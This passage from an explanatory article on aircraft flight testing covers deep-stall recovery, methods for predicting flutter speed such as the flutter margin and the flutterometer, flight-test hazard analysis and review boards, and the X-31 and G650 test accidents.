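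Nguyen and colleagues applied this to NASA's model of a generic regional jet with a T-tail and an aft centre of gravity. They found a stable branch above 30 degrees that extended to the elevator's nose-down limit of 20 degrees, so holding the elevator fully nose-down would not free the aircraft. They then had the computer move the elevator back and forth between its stops. The usual simplified analysis, which treats the forces as proportional to small disturbances, put the best frequency at one cycle every 9 seconds. In the full simulation, rocking the aircraft at that frequency failed, but one cycle every 16 seconds worked.

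That result applies to a simulation without roll, yaw or engine thrust. At the One-Eleven's rate of descent, an aircraft would also lose nearly 3,000 feet in one 16-second cycle.

The mapping is limited by the quality of the aerodynamic data, and Nguyen and colleagues say reliable data beyond the stall does not usually exist for many airliners. A separate family of states, such as a flat spin, may not connect to the curve the engineer starts from, so the search has to begin from many places. A search for steady states can also miss motions that never become steady. F/A-18 pilots encountered one such motion, the "falling leaf", in which the aircraft swings from side to side in roll and yaw as it falls. The US Navy later revised the flight-control software to suppress it.

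### What still surprises testers

Limiters, stick pushers and telemetry have made it much harder to enter a deep stall by accident. NASA has also entered deep stalls deliberately, to study how to get into and out of them safely. In 1983, after simulator tests, its pilots made 20 flights in a modified Schweizer sailplane and reached angles of attack of up to 72 degrees, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Flight Test Files*.

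The remaining surprises tend to come from a wing or a sensor that has changed since the engineers set the limits. According to an NTSB report on the Hawker 900XP business jet, a stick shaker vibrates the control column as a warning at 7% to 9% above the stalling speed, and a pusher acts if the pilot does nothing. In February 2024 a Hawker 900XP stalled just as the shaker started, at about 117.5 knots, and crashed. NTSB (2025) found that both devices had activated at appropriate speeds. It attributed the early stall to wing contamination, either from ice or from recent maintenance. If the shaker normally gives an 8% speed margin, the wing had lost about 14% of its maximum lift.

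A change made to fix one problem can cause another. After the X-31, a research aircraft for flight beyond the stall, had a departure at 60 degrees angle of attack, testers changed its airspeed probe to get better measurements there. The new probe had no working heater. In 1995 ice blocked it, and the pilot ejected before the aircraft crashed. The Flight Test Safety Committee's *Flight Test Safety Fact* (2024) adds that the checklist for returning to base still did not account for the unheated probe.

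Even the angle at which a clean wing stalls can differ from the prediction. In 2011 a Gulfstream business jet stalled just above the runway during a take-off test, at a lower angle than its engineers had calculated, and was too low to recover.

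## From 1964: predicting flutter speed from tests flown below it

Flutter begins at the speed where the damping of some vibration mode falls to zero. Engineers can measure damping at lower, safer speeds, whereas a pilot approaching a deep stall in small steps may have no measurement that shows how near the tipping point is. If engineers can work out how the damping will go on falling, they can estimate the flutter speed without flying there. But the damping often starts to fall only when the aircraft is already close to that speed.

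### One test point

The crew flies to a planned speed and altitude and holds both. Usually, an electronic signal then drives small vanes on the wing tips, or the aircraft's own control surfaces, to shake the aircraft. In a sweep, the shaking moves steadily through a range of frequencies. The vanes on the Boeing 747 went from 1.5 to 7 cycles a second in 90 seconds. In a dwell, the crew shakes the aircraft at one resonant frequency, stops abruptly, and lets the vibration die away.

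Accelerometers in the wings and tail measure the response, and telemetry sends it to the control room, where engineers estimate each mode's frequency and damping. Until the 1970s they mostly did this by hand from the decaying trace. If the amplitude halves in five cycles, the damping coefficient is

g = ln 2 / (5π) = 4.4%

Some engineers quote the damping ratio instead, which is half of g, so the same vibration has a damping ratio of 2.2%.

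Two modes with similar frequencies overlap in the trace. Engineers can filter one out, or add and subtract the left and right wing signals to separate modes in which the wings move together from those in which they move in opposite directions. Since the 1970s, computers have estimated frequency and damping during the flight by fitting a mathematical model to the response.

The engineers plot the new values against speed and extrapolate to the next test point, and the test director decides whether to go on. Clearing a whole envelope takes many repetitions. Kehoe counts 177 sweeps for the Gulfstream III business jet and 489 for the F-14 fighter.

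He considers the acceleration from one test point to the next the most critical part. Nobody is calculating damping during those seconds, and the engineers can only watch the raw traces and rely on experience.

### Gradual and abrupt flutter

The following damping coefficients are invented. They describe two modes on two different aircraft, each measured every 40 knots.

| Speed (KEAS) | Gradual mode | Abrupt mode |
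|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 340 | 4.2% | 4.3% |
| 380 | 3.2% | 4.5% |
| 420 | 2.0% | 4.4% |
| Flutter begins | 476 KEAS | 445 KEAS |

For the gradual mode, suppose the team has flown to 380 KEAS. A straight line through the last two damping measurements reaches zero at 508 KEAS, and a curve through all three reaches zero at 476, the correct flutter speed. At 420 KEAS, the line predicts 2.2% damping and the curve 2.0%. Damping measurements can easily scatter by more than that difference, so the next test point may not show which is right. But both forecasts show that damping is falling and that flutter is roughly 100 knots away.

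The same curve fitted to the first three points of the abrupt mode reaches zero damping at about 824 KEAS. At 420 KEAS the damping is slightly lower than forecast, and a new curve through the last three points reaches zero at about 606 KEAS. The new curve predicts a comfortable 4.0% damping at the next test point, 460 KEAS, but the aircraft flutters at 445 KEAS.

Flutter can start abruptly because the damping from the air can keep growing with airspeed until the bending and twisting frequencies come close together. The exchange of energy between the two motions can then overwhelm that damping within a few knots.

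Kehoe describes two flight tests that went well, both with modes whose damping fell gradually as speed rose. On a KC-135 tanker with new winglets, two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second coupled, and their damping fell until the team judged it unsafe to continue. An F-16 carrying a certain mix of missiles, bombs and fuel tanks vibrated at a limited amplitude instead of breaking up, so its crew could safely fly to the speed where damping reached zero. A straight line through the earlier measurements had predicted that speed closely.

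He gives three reasons why flutter testing is still hazardous. Testers probably could not foresee a sudden change between two test points in time to avoid it, damping trends do not extrapolate reliably, and, as on the AT-8, the warning comes only near the flutter speed.

### The Zimmerman-Weissenburger margin

In 1964 Norman Zimmerman and Jason Weissenburger published a quantity that changes more steadily than damping. They considered a wing with two modes, bending and twisting. After a disturbance, each mode vibrates at a frequency ω, in radians per second, and dies away at a rate d, so that its motion follows e^(λt) with λ = −d ± iω. The four values of λ for the two modes solve one equation:

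λ⁴ + A₃λ³ + A₂λ² + A₁λ + A₀ = 0

The coefficients depend on the wing's mass and stiffness and on the airflow. The nineteenth-century mathematician Edward Routh had found how to tell from such coefficients alone whether any motion grows. For this equation, flutter begins when A₁A₂A₃ − A₁² − A₀A₃² falls to zero. Zimmerman and Weissenburger divided that expression by A₃² to get the flutter margin:

F = A₂(A₁/A₃) − (A₁/A₃)² − A₀

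Engineers cannot measure the coefficients directly, but they can measure the two frequencies and the two decay rates. Written in those terms, with some algebra, the margin is

F = [d₁d₂ / (d₁ + d₂)²] × [(ω₂ + ω₁)² + (d₁ + d₂)²] × [(ω₂ − ω₁)² + (d₁ + d₂)²]

F is positive while both vibrations die away, and it reaches zero when either decay rate does. It also shrinks as the two frequencies approach each other, which often happens well before the damping falls. Suppose the frequencies are 20 and 40 radians per second and both decay rates are 1 per second, which makes F about 364,000. At a higher speed, the frequencies are 24 and 36 and both decay rates are 1.2. An engineer who looked only at damping would conclude that the wing had become more stable, but F has dropped by 63% to 135,000.

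The near-straight line comes from the way the airflow enters the equations. Aerodynamic stiffness is proportional to dynamic pressure, q. If the air forces respond without delay and the structure's own damping is negligible, F contains only a constant, a term in q and a term in q². In the simplest case, with no damping at all,

F = ¼[(D − aq)² − bq²] = ¼[D² − 2aDq + (a² − b)q²]

D is the difference between the squares of the two frequencies in still air, a is the rate at which the airflow brings them together, and b measures how strongly the airflow couples the two modes. The two q² terms have opposite signs, so they mostly cancel when a² and b are of similar size, leaving a line that falls steadily to zero. Otherwise the line bends, and engineers fit a curve instead.

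Two or three measurements at low speed can therefore give a usable forecast, provided that only two modes take part and engineers can measure the damping of both. The damping is hard to measure because, as flutter approaches, one mode usually becomes so heavily damped that it barely shows in the response. Bennett (1982), in *Application of Zimmerman Flutter-Margin Criterion to a Wind-Tunnel Model*, gives this difficulty as the reason few people had used the method in its first 15 years.

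### Bennett's wind-tunnel study

Bennett, an engineer at NASA's Langley centre, applied the margin to a model wing that had fluttered in a tunnel at Mach 0.6 and Mach 0.9. The operators kept the Mach number constant and raised the dynamic pressure by making the gas denser. The two modes had frequencies of 5.2 and 19.2 cycles a second in still air.

At both Mach numbers F fell along a nearly straight line, except close to zero dynamic pressure, and reached zero near the measured flutter point. But Bennett took most of the frequencies and damping values from a computer model of the wing, so the straight line mainly shows that F behaves well when its inputs are free of measurement error. He had real damping measurements for only one of the two modes, at Mach 0.9. F calculated from these gave a close estimate of the flutter point when the measurements were taken near it, but the values below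 a dynamic pressure of 80 pounds per square foot scattered too much to allow a forecast.

He also tried a simplified margin that needs only the frequencies:

F = ¼(ω₂² − ω₁²)²

The simplified margin reaches zero only when the frequencies meet. At Mach 0.6 they nearly met, and the simplified margin stayed close to the full one. At Mach 0.9 they were still well apart when the wing fluttered, and the simplified margin overestimated the flutter dynamic pressure by 30%, or about 14% in speed. Bennett advised against using the simplified version in general.

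### A wing built to flutter

Lind (2003) points out in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods* that test teams had used methods like these for years but rarely flew close enough to flutter to find out whether the forecasts were right. In 1997, NASA's Dryden centre in California, now called Armstrong, proposed an experiment to check them. Its engineers would carry a small wing under an F-15 fighter and fly until the wing was about to flutter.

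*A Flight Test to Demonstrate Flutter and Evaluate the Flutterometer* (Lind, Voracek and colleagues, 2002) describes the Aerostructures Test Wing, which had a span of 18 inches and weighed 2.66 pounds. It stuck out sideways from a box beneath the F-15's fuselage. The builders used foam, fibreglass and carbon fibre, with no large metal parts, so that debris would not damage the fighter. They designed the wing to flutter near Mach 0.80 at 10,000 feet, a condition the F-15 could easily reach.

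Its flutter speed was hard to predict beforehand. In the first computer model, tiny changes in mass greatly changed the predicted flutter speed, and the model could not match both the frequencies and the mode shapes that engineers measured on the ground. The team replaced it with a model that combined calculated masses with the measured frequencies and mode shapes.

In March 2001 the team flew a check flight with weights in the wing's boom that raised the flutter speed well above any speed the aircraft would reach. They then changed the weights and made four flights in April, covering 21 test points in order of increasing dynamic pressure. The points lay between Mach 0.50 and 0.83 and between 10,000 and 20,000 feet. At each point the pilot flew level for 30 seconds while instruments recorded the wing's response to turbulence. Patches on the wing that stretch when a voltage is applied then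 shook it for a minute, at a frequency rising from 5 to 35 cycles a second.

The control room used two forecasts. One was extrapolated from the damping, and the other came from a new tool, the flutterometer, which combined the flight measurements with the computer model.

| April flight | Highest test point (KEAS) | Flutter speed from damping (KEAS) | Flutter speed from flutterometer (KEAS) |
|---|---|---|---|
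| 1 | 274 | no reasonable value | 405 |
| 2 | 356 | scattered, then reasonable at the end | 405 |
| 3 | 438 | about 460 | 405 |
| 4 | 445 | 470 | 405 |

After the last test point, the pilot accelerated slowly, by about Mach 0.01 each second. At Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, about 460 KEAS, the test wing began to flutter. About two seconds later it broke near the tip and lost its boom and a fifth of its area. The F-15 was undamaged.

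The engineers knew that flutter was imminent and had hoped to save the wing. They told the pilot to abort as soon as they saw the vibration grow, but the wing broke in about the time it took to give the order. The last forecast from damping, made only 15 knots below the flutter speed, was 10 knots too high. Different ways of drawing the damping curve gave forecasts up to 30 knots apart.

### How the flutterometer works

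The flutterometer starts from a computer model of the wing. At each test point it compares the model's predicted response with the one the sensors measured. If they differ, it widens the range of possible values for the model's stiffness, damping and air forces until the predicted responses include the measured one. It then finds the highest speed at which every version of the model within that range is still stable.

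Lind (2003), in *Flight Testing with the Flutterometer*, analyzes a test point at Mach 0.60 and 20,000 feet. To cover the measurements, the model needed uncertainties of 4% in stiffness, 2% in the air forces and 73% in damping. The stiffness and air-force uncertainties affected the flutter speed most, although they were much smaller. The unadjusted model gave a flutter speed of 445 KEAS at that Mach number, and allowing for the uncertainties reduced it to 405.

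Engineers got a usable warning on the first flight, when the damping curve gave none. The tool also turns a difference between prediction and measurement into a lower speed limit, which simply comparing the two does not do.

However, the forecast stayed at 405 KEAS even as the wing flew safely past that speed. The team had programmed the flutterometer so that its uncertainties could grow but never shrink, reasoning that an error seen once might be present even at test points where the sensors missed it. The errors found at the first test point were already as large as any found later, so later data did not change the forecast. After the flights, the researchers changed the program to correct the model itself, and the new version came within 10 knots of the actual flutter speed using data from any test point. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because they already knew that speed.

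Luck also helped make the original version's predictions conservative. The model already underestimated the flutter speed, and widening its uncertainties could only lower the prediction further. A model that overestimated the speed would have been a harder test of the method. The tool also can't account for anything missing from the model, such as a third mode that takes part in the flutter.

### Five methods on the same data

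Lind later ran five methods on the recorded flights: damping extrapolation, the flutter margin, the flutterometer, and two that avoid measuring damping directly. The first of these two uses the envelope function, a smooth outline around a decaying vibration whose centre shifts later in time as the damping falls. The second, the autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) method, models each reading of the wing's response to turbulence as a combination of earlier readings and random noise, and calculates a stability margin from the fitted coefficients.

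All these methods assume that Mach number stays constant while dynamic pressure rises, so in practice the aircraft repeats the same Mach number at lower altitudes. Lind first analysed the data this way, using three altitudes at each Mach number. The table gives some of the resulting flutter speeds in feet per second. A dash marks an impossible result, such as a negative speed.

| Mach number | Damping | Flutter margin | Envelope | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference value |
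|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 657 | – | 696 | 715 | 697 | 705 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 843 | 837 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 870 | 884 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

The wing fluttered only near Mach 0.8, so the other reference values come from the model and from assumptions about the wing's behaviour. They are a weaker check, particularly on the flutterometer, which uses the same model. At Mach 0.80 the flutter margin method was almost exactly right, and three of the other methods predicted flutter speeds 11 to 15 feet per second too high.

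In a second analysis, Lind used the test points in the order the team flew them, regardless of Mach number, to try to forecast the flutter speed at 10,000 feet. The four methods that used only flight data gave scattered predictions or none below 350 KEAS, but above that speed they converged on 460 KEAS, with damping extrapolation and the flutter margin doing best. The flutterometer's predictions were low throughout.

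Most of this is due to the damping itself, which showed no clear decline until somewhere between 350 and 375 KEAS, roughly three-quarters of the flutter speed or more. A curve fitted to the earlier values therefore could not show the decline. The measurements were also poor at low speed, where noise often hid the bending mode, which was the mode that eventually fluttered. Only 15 of the 21 test points gave a usable estimate of its damping. Each low Mach number had at most two good points, so Lind could not properly fit a curve that needs three.

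An earlier comparison, *Flutter Prediction from Flight Flutter Test Data* (Dimitriadis and Cooper, 2001), tested five methods on two simulated aircraft rather than in flight. For simple structures, a method that reconstructs the equations of motion from the response did best. For larger structures with more modes, damping extrapolation and the envelope function were the most reliable. An airliner has many more modes than the NASA wing, so the flutter margin's good result on that wing may not carry over to an airliner.

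Lind proposes that at low speeds, where damping data don't help predict flutter, a team use the flutterometer's conservative estimate, then rely more on flight data as the aircraft approaches that estimate. This is sensible for a mode that develops gradually, but for an abrupt one the last few steps would still depend on the model.

### The speed margin and the damping limit

Regulators require a safety margin instead of relying on a forecast of the exact flutter speed. The US rule for airliners requires the aircraft to be free of flutter up to 15% beyond its design dive speed, in equivalent airspeed. For an aircraft with a dive speed of 400 KEAS, the limit is 460 KEAS, where the dynamic pressure is 32% higher. Flight tests go only as far as the dive speed. Above that, engineers show that the aircraft is free of flutter by analysis, using a model they have checked against ground and flight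 measurements.

Testers also use a limit on damping. They approach the flutter boundary until the damping coefficient falls to 3% or the aircraft reaches the edge of its planned envelope, according to *Safe Flutter Determination for Wings Undergoing Large Deflections* (de Boer, Karpel and Sodja, 2023).

Each requirement rules out a mode that the other allows. Suppose both invented aircraft have a dive speed of 400 KEAS. The gradual mode flutters at 476 KEAS, which meets the speed requirement, but its damping at 400 KEAS is about 2.6%, below the required minimum. The abrupt mode has about 4.5% damping at 400 KEAS, well above the minimum, but it flutters at 445 KEAS, too low to meet the speed requirement.

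A flight test to 400 KEAS would reveal the problem with the gradual mode but not the abrupt one, because nothing measured by then suggests flutter below 800 KEAS. The abrupt mode also meets the US rule that damping must not drop sharply as the aircraft nears its dive speed. Only the analysis can catch the problem, so a mistake in the model would leave the aircraft with a margin of 45 knots instead of 60 without anyone knowing.

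An overcautious forecast can also limit an aircraft's speed unnecessarily. A wing that flutters at 460 KEAS can have a dive speed of 400. If its designers had to accept the flutterometer's prediction of 405, the dive speed could be no more than 352.

### Flexible aircraft: the X-56A and FLIPASED

Long, slender wings save fuel but bend easily and tend to flutter at lower speeds. Stiffening them adds weight. The control system could instead suppress the vibration by moving the control surfaces, and researchers have built unmanned aircraft to test this.

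Lockheed Martin built the X-56A for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and NASA later flew it. The aircraft has a 28-foot span and interchangeable wings. It first flew in 2013 with stiff wings. Its flexible wings were designed to flutter within the flight envelope unless the control system prevented it.

The EU-funded project FLIPASED built P-FLEX, an aircraft with a 7-metre span and a weight of 70 kg. *Flutter Flight Testing* (Soal, Schwochow and colleagues, 2024) describes its 2023 flights in Germany. As with NASA's wing, the first predictions differed. A model built from the design drawings and material properties predicted flutter at 46 metres per second, with the two wings moving in opposite directions. A model based on ground vibration measurements and adjusted after early flights predicted it at 56 metres per second, with the wings moving together.

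The team planned to fly at 44 to 52 metres per second in steps of 2, then up to 54 in steps of 1, with the flutter-suppressing controller off. The aircraft would then land so engineers could check the results before going further. The pilots flew in steady circles, which let them hold a constant speed for longer than on the straight legs of an oval track.

A small onboard computer used data from sixteen motion sensors to estimate frequency and damping every two seconds, relying only on vibration caused by the air. The damping ratio of the wing's twisting mode fell from 3.3% at 44 metres per second to 0.4% at 54. Engineers concluded that flutter would begin between 56 and 58 metres per second. If the 3% limit applies to the damping coefficient, which is twice the ratio, a team that followed it would have stopped at about 50 metres per second.

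The aircraft next flew beyond the predicted flutter speed with a controller suppressing the vibration. Because it might have been stable at that speed without the controller, the team then switched the controller off and flew towards flutter. The air was rough, and the pilots could hold the speed only to within about 3 metres per second. Near 56 metres per second, the wings oscillated strongly and suffered structural damage. This fits the forecast from damping, although the speed was uncertain by more than the width of the forecast. An updated computer model had predicted flutter at 52, a speed the aircraft had already passed without fluttering.

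In 1995 Kehoe hoped for continuous monitoring of stability, so that aircraft would no longer have to accelerate between test points without it. P-FLEX's system updated its estimate every two seconds, but each estimate used the previous 40 seconds of data. That works at a steady speed, but an aircraft that accelerates into abrupt flutter would break up long before the estimate changed much.

### Finding the boundary without reaching it

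De Boer and colleagues instead attach a small mass that delays flutter, so they can more safely test the wing at a speed where it would otherwise flutter. At that speed, they shake the mass. The shaker can supply exactly the force needed to accelerate the mass, so that the wing moves as if the mass were not there. At most speeds a bare wing's vibration would die away or grow, but at its flutter speed it would continue steadily. The researchers therefore look for the speed and frequency at which the shaker's force exactly balances the inertia of the added mass, which must be the bare wing's flutter speed and frequency.

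They tested this in a wind tunnel on a very flexible wing. They first let the wing flutter to measure the true boundary, then used the method to find it without reaching flutter. At an angle of attack of 4 degrees, the version that accounted for the mass moving in more than one direction gave a speed 4.8% below the one at which flutter stopped as the tunnel slowed down. The simpler version, which accounted for only one direction, gave a speed 8.2% below it. Both errors are on the safe side. On a real aircraft, however, the crew would still have to fly to the bare wing's flutter speed, or very near it, and rely on the added mass to keep the wing stable.

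Other researchers are trying to get more from measurements at a single test point. In *Prediction of Critical Aeroelastic Damping Using Dynamic Eigen Decomposition of Sensor Measurements*, Kim (2026) adds artificial damping, positive or negative, to the equations of motion and searches for the combination of damping and dynamic pressure at which a vibration would neither grow nor die away. The amount he has to add gives the true damping at that dynamic pressure. He claims this predicts the damping up to the flutter point and beyond without multiple tests. He demonstrates the method on a simulated straight wing with four flaps. A real wing in flight is a harder case, and noise hid the critical mode at six of NASA's 21 test points.

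## Hazard analysis, review boards and the authority to stop, with the 2011 Gulfstream accident

The small test wing that NASA flew beneath an F-15 broke about two seconds after it began to flutter, roughly the time the engineers needed to tell the pilot to abort. That is too little time to weigh a risk, so test organisations make most decisions about risk before the flight. They list what could go wrong, decide who may accept the risk, and agree on what will make them stop.

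### Listing the hazards

Testers call this list a test hazard analysis. The US rules for certification flights are in the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management* (2021), an order the agency first published in the late 1990s. A later talk, *Update on FAA Order 4040.26 Aircraft Certification Service Flight Test Risk Management*, described work on the next revision.

A hazard is an event that could do harm, such as flutter or loss of control. The team lists its possible causes and traces each one back as far as it can. It then records the effect, which is the injury or damage that would follow. The team rates the severity of that effect and the probability of the hazard. Precautions reduce the severity or probability beforehand. The corrective action is what the crew will do if the hazard occurs anyway.

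The following entry is for a flutter test of an invented aircraft with a design dive speed of 400 KEAS.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test | Shake the aircraft at 10,000 feet, from 300 to 400 KEAS in steps of 20 knots |
| Hazard | Flutter of the wing or tail |
| Causes | (1) Damping falls sharply between two test points. (2) The shaker does not excite the dangerous mode. (3) A control surface is heavier behind its hinge than the analysis assumed. (4) The pilot overshoots the planned speed. |
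| Effect | The structure breaks, and the aircraft and crew are lost |
| Severity | Catastrophic |
| Probability | Occasional |
| Precautions | (1) Use 10-knot steps above 360 KEAS, and stop if any damping coefficient falls below 3%. (2) Find every predicted mode in the response before leaving a test point. (3) Check the balance of control surfaces after painting or repair. (4) Rehearse the speed changes in a simulator. |
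| Corrective action | Reduce power and pull up gently to lose speed. Bail out if the controls do not respond. |

Numbering links each precaution to a cause, so a cause with no precaution is easy to spot. The FAA wants each precaution to be specific and something the crew can control or confirm, such as a completed simulator session. An instruction to fly carefully would probably not qualify.

The corrective action is the weakest entry because abrupt flutter may break the wing before the aircraft slows down. The crew's safety therefore depends mostly on the precautions, and the 3% limit may not give warning of abrupt flutter either. Some programmes also set a numerical criterion for continuing the test and stop if it is not met.

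### Who may accept the risk

The FAA's order includes a sample table that combines severity and probability into a risk level.

| Severity | Frequent | Probable | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Avoid | High | High | Medium | Low |
| Hazardous | Avoid | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Major | High | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Minor | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

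"Avoid" means that the team must not fly the test unless it can reduce the probability or the severity. The risk level also decides who can approve the plan:

- Low: the project's own test pilot or flight test engineer.
- Medium: a flight safety officer, or another FAA test pilot or engineer who did not help to write the plan.
- High: the manager of a flight test section. If that manager is flying the test, another section manager or a higher-level manager can approve the plan.

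The flutter test is high risk because its severity is catastrophic and its probability is occasional. The FAA defines "occasional" as infrequent and "remote" as rare, and says these levels are subjective and unrelated to the numerical failure rates used in certification. Changing the probability to "remote" would lower the flutter test to medium risk and let a colleague approve it instead of a manager. The FAA's list of typical ratings makes such a change easier to question, because it rates spin tests and flights above the maximum operating speed as high risk.

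The FAA uses the risk level before precautions to decide who must approve a test. Air Force review boards have traditionally used the residual risk, the risk left after all precautions are in place. The higher the residual risk, the more senior the officer who must accept it, up to the general commanding the test centre for high risk. The board only advises, and that officer decides.

The residual rule keeps senior officers' attention on tests that are still dangerous after precautions are taken. But it lets a team that overrates its precautions send its plan to a more junior approver. Under the FAA's rule, the manager sees the plan no matter how good the precautions look, but has more tests to review. The FAA's approach seems safer for hazards that the engineers do not yet understand, because those are the hazards for which they are least able to judge their precautions.

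The Air Force reissued its test safety review policy in November 2022 (Air Force Test Center, 2022). The 412th Test Wing's *412TW Test Safety Handbook* explains how to apply the policy at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A supplement to the policy's previous edition, written for another wing, had moved approval of low-risk tests from the group commander to the squadron commander (Air Force Test Center, 2020).

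### Technical and safety reviews

Technical reviewers first check that the aircraft is ready, that engineers have finished the necessary ground tests and analyses, and that the planned flights will produce the data the project needs. A safety review board then examines the hazards, their ratings and the precautions. The FAA separates the two reviews because its safety reviews had often drifted into subjects with little relation to safety. If a project combines them, the safety part usually comes last, and the FAA warns against rushing it.

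For low-risk tests, reviewers can usually read the plan separately and send comments, but the FAA prefers a meeting for medium and high risk. Its order recommends including people from outside the project who have worked on similar tests, because they notice things the project team has overlooked. Only the approver and the FAA's flight crew must attend. The Air Force Test Center's 2020 supplement allowed independent reviewers to come from within the test unit. Reviewers from the unit know the aircraft and are easier to find, but they are more likely to share the team's assumptions and deadlines. NASA's Armstrong centre uses an independent review team, which reports to an airworthiness and flight safety review board.

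A board that meets once, before the first flight, can only judge predictions. According to *Test Plan/Card Creation and Approval*, one European manufacturer also has an Envelope Opening Group, which reviews the data after each flight that expands the envelope. The group has three members from the company and two from the air force's test centre. If it is satisfied, its chairman takes the data and a recommendation to the director of flight test, who decides whether to allow the next step. The group does not review flights within the cleared envelope unless something unexpected happens.

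### Test cards, the control room and stopping

The crew flies from test cards, which state how to perform each test. According to the card for the G650's last flight, the pilots were to reduce the right engine to idle at a set speed, pull on the control column with 60 to 65 pounds of force, gradually raise the nose to 9 degrees, and hold it there until the aircraft reached a target speed.

Before the flight, the FAA expects the crew to go through the test cards together, including the expected results, the limits, the conditions for stopping, and what each person will monitor. Crews may change a test point later only if the change stays within the approved plan, does not increase the risk, and every crew member agrees to it. This rule covers changes like the unscheduled stall that ended in the Challenger's crash.

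In a typical control room, a test conductor runs the sequence and speaks to the pilot, while specialists watch the telemetry for their own subject, such as loads, flutter or engines. This takes practice, but Hashii and Thompson write that some teams count any control-room session towards an engineer's qualification, so someone who has watched an avionics test can go on to monitor a loads test. Hashii and Thompson would rather have that engineer practise a loads test with the simulator, using the same displays as the real control room.

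Under the FAA's order, anyone on the flight or ground crew may stop a test at any time if they think the risk of continuing is unacceptable. If the team finds that it underestimated a risk, it must stop that test and reassess, and it may need another formal review before flying it again. It makes sense for stopping to be easier than restarting, because an unnecessary stop usually only delays the test. But people use their authority to stop only when they recognise that something is wrong, and they may not all have the same information.

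### The X-31, January 1995

The X-31's flight computers used airspeed to decide how far to move the controls. On 19 January 1995 the German test pilot Karl-Heinz Lang was returning to Edwards when ice began to block the aircraft's new airspeed probe. He had switched on the probe's heater and believed it was working.

Engineers in the control room knew that it was not connected and discussed this among themselves. Lang did not hear that it might not be connected until shortly before he lost control. The chase pilot, who was flying nearby to watch for problems, could not hear the conversation.

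The computers used an airspeed lower than the true one, so they moved the controls too far. If they used 140 knots when the true airspeed was 200, for example, the dynamic pressure would be about twice the value in their calculations, and each correction would be about twice as strong as it should be. The X-31 began to oscillate and pitched up past 90 degrees, and Lang ejected.

NASA's investigators also criticised the hazard analysis. Rockwell, which built the aircraft, had underestimated the effect of a large airspeed error because it assumed the computers would switch to a backup mode. NASA had repeated the analysis with the same assumption, so the second analysis gave little independent protection. The new probe made a large airspeed error more likely, which was a good reason to re-examine the assumption.

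Staff in the control room had the information and could have told Lang to select the backup mode. NASA later made a training film about the accident. The FAA's briefing guide has crews go over inoperative equipment and any changes since the last flight, which covers two of the things that went wrong.

### The G650's stall angle

On 2 April 2011 a prototype of Gulfstream's G650 business jet stalled as it left the runway at Roswell, New Mexico, and crashed, killing both pilots and both flight test engineers. The events leading to the crash began with a number that a review board had accepted. Most of what follows comes from the NTSB's *Crash During Experimental Test Flight* (2012).

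Gulfstream was measuring how much runway the aircraft needed if an engine failed during take-off. The pilot raises the nose at one speed, the aircraft lifts off at a slightly higher one, and it must reach a third, the take-off safety speed, by a height of 35 feet. A lower safety speed shortens the take-off, and Gulfstream had guaranteed a take-off distance of 6,000 feet.

Close to the ground, a wing produces more lift at a given angle of attack but stalls at a smaller angle. Engineers expected the G650, in the configuration used on the accident flight, to stall at an angle of attack of 14.7 degrees when away from the ground. They subtracted 2 degrees for flight near the ground, a figure taken from wind-tunnel tests and also used on earlier Gulfstream aircraft. The safety review board saw this figure at a meeting on 7 October 2010. About 30 people attended, including the four who later died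 in the accident.

In March 2011 the engineer leading the take-off tests reduced the allowance to about 1.6 degrees, which put the predicted stall at 13.1 degrees. He based this on flight measurements, but wrongly assumed that the wing's maximum lift was about the same near the ground as away from it. He and the chief flight test engineer had also raised the stick shaker's stall-warning angle from 11.6 to 12.3 degrees, because early warnings were interrupting the tests. This cut the margin below the predicted stall from 1.5 degrees to 0.8. The head of the aircraft performance group later said she had not known that such a small change would nearly halve the margin. Engineers discussed both changes at a meeting on 24 March, but the safety review board did not meet again.

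The aircraft stalled at 11.2 degrees. Another board meeting would not have prevented the stall if the board had only restored its original figures. With the original allowance of 2 degrees, the predicted stall would have been at 12.7 degrees, and a warning at 11.6 degrees would still have come after the actual stall. The allowance needed to be more than 3 degrees, so the original assumption introduced a larger error than the later change did.

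### Two earlier warnings

The G650 had already stalled near the ground twice, and both times it rolled 8 degrees to the right just after lifting off.

| Date | Predicted stall angle | Actual stall angle | Explanation at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November 2010 | 12.2° | 11.6° | The pilot raised the nose too far |
| 14 March 2011 | 12.2° | 11.0° | The aircraft was flying slightly sideways, with its yaw damper off |
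| 2 April 2011 | 13.1° | 11.2° | The aircraft crashed |

The predictions for the first two flights use the board's 2-degree allowance and a different flap setting. The actual stall angles come from analysis after the crash.

After the first roll the crew repeated the test straight away, and it went well. The pilot later shared data with colleagues showing that the angle of attack had reached only 11.5 degrees, but nobody at the meeting considered whether the aircraft had stalled below its predicted angle. The team concluded that pilots should practise easier versions of the test first. This was a reasonable precaution against raising the nose too far, but the team did not check the stall prediction.

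After the second roll, the pilots thought the aircraft had stalled, and the lead test engineer feared the same. But the angle of attack in the data had reached only 11.5 degrees, and he expected no stall below 13, so he and a senior test pilot decided that the aircraft could not have stalled. They blamed the roll on sideways flight, which they thought was worse because the yaw damper, a system that reduces side-to-side swings of the nose, was switched off.

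In the predict-test-validate cycle, this result should have made the engineers doubt the prediction, but they used the prediction to reject the evidence against it. By the board's own allowance, the gap was also 0.7 degrees rather than 1.5. The restriction that kept the yaw damper off dated from March 2011, so it could not explain the roll the previous November, which was in the same direction, by the same amount and at nearly the same angle of attack.

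The engineers did use their authority to stop, suspending engine-out take-offs until the yaw damper was working again. But once it was, they had no reason to wait any longer, and the tests resumed on the day of the accident.

The NTSB cites a rule in a US Navy test pilot school manual that testers should stop after an unexpected result until they have analysed and explained it. That rule alone might not have helped at Gulfstream, where the engineers thought they had an explanation. The company had no adequate process for making senior engineers review such an event before testing continued. It had investigated similar rolls during tests of two earlier jets, one of which scraped a wingtip and the other landed hard. The FAA took part in those flights, which were for certification, and Gulfstream's chief test pilot thought this might explain the closer attention. The G650 rolls did no damage,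 but they provided enough data to calculate the true stall angle.

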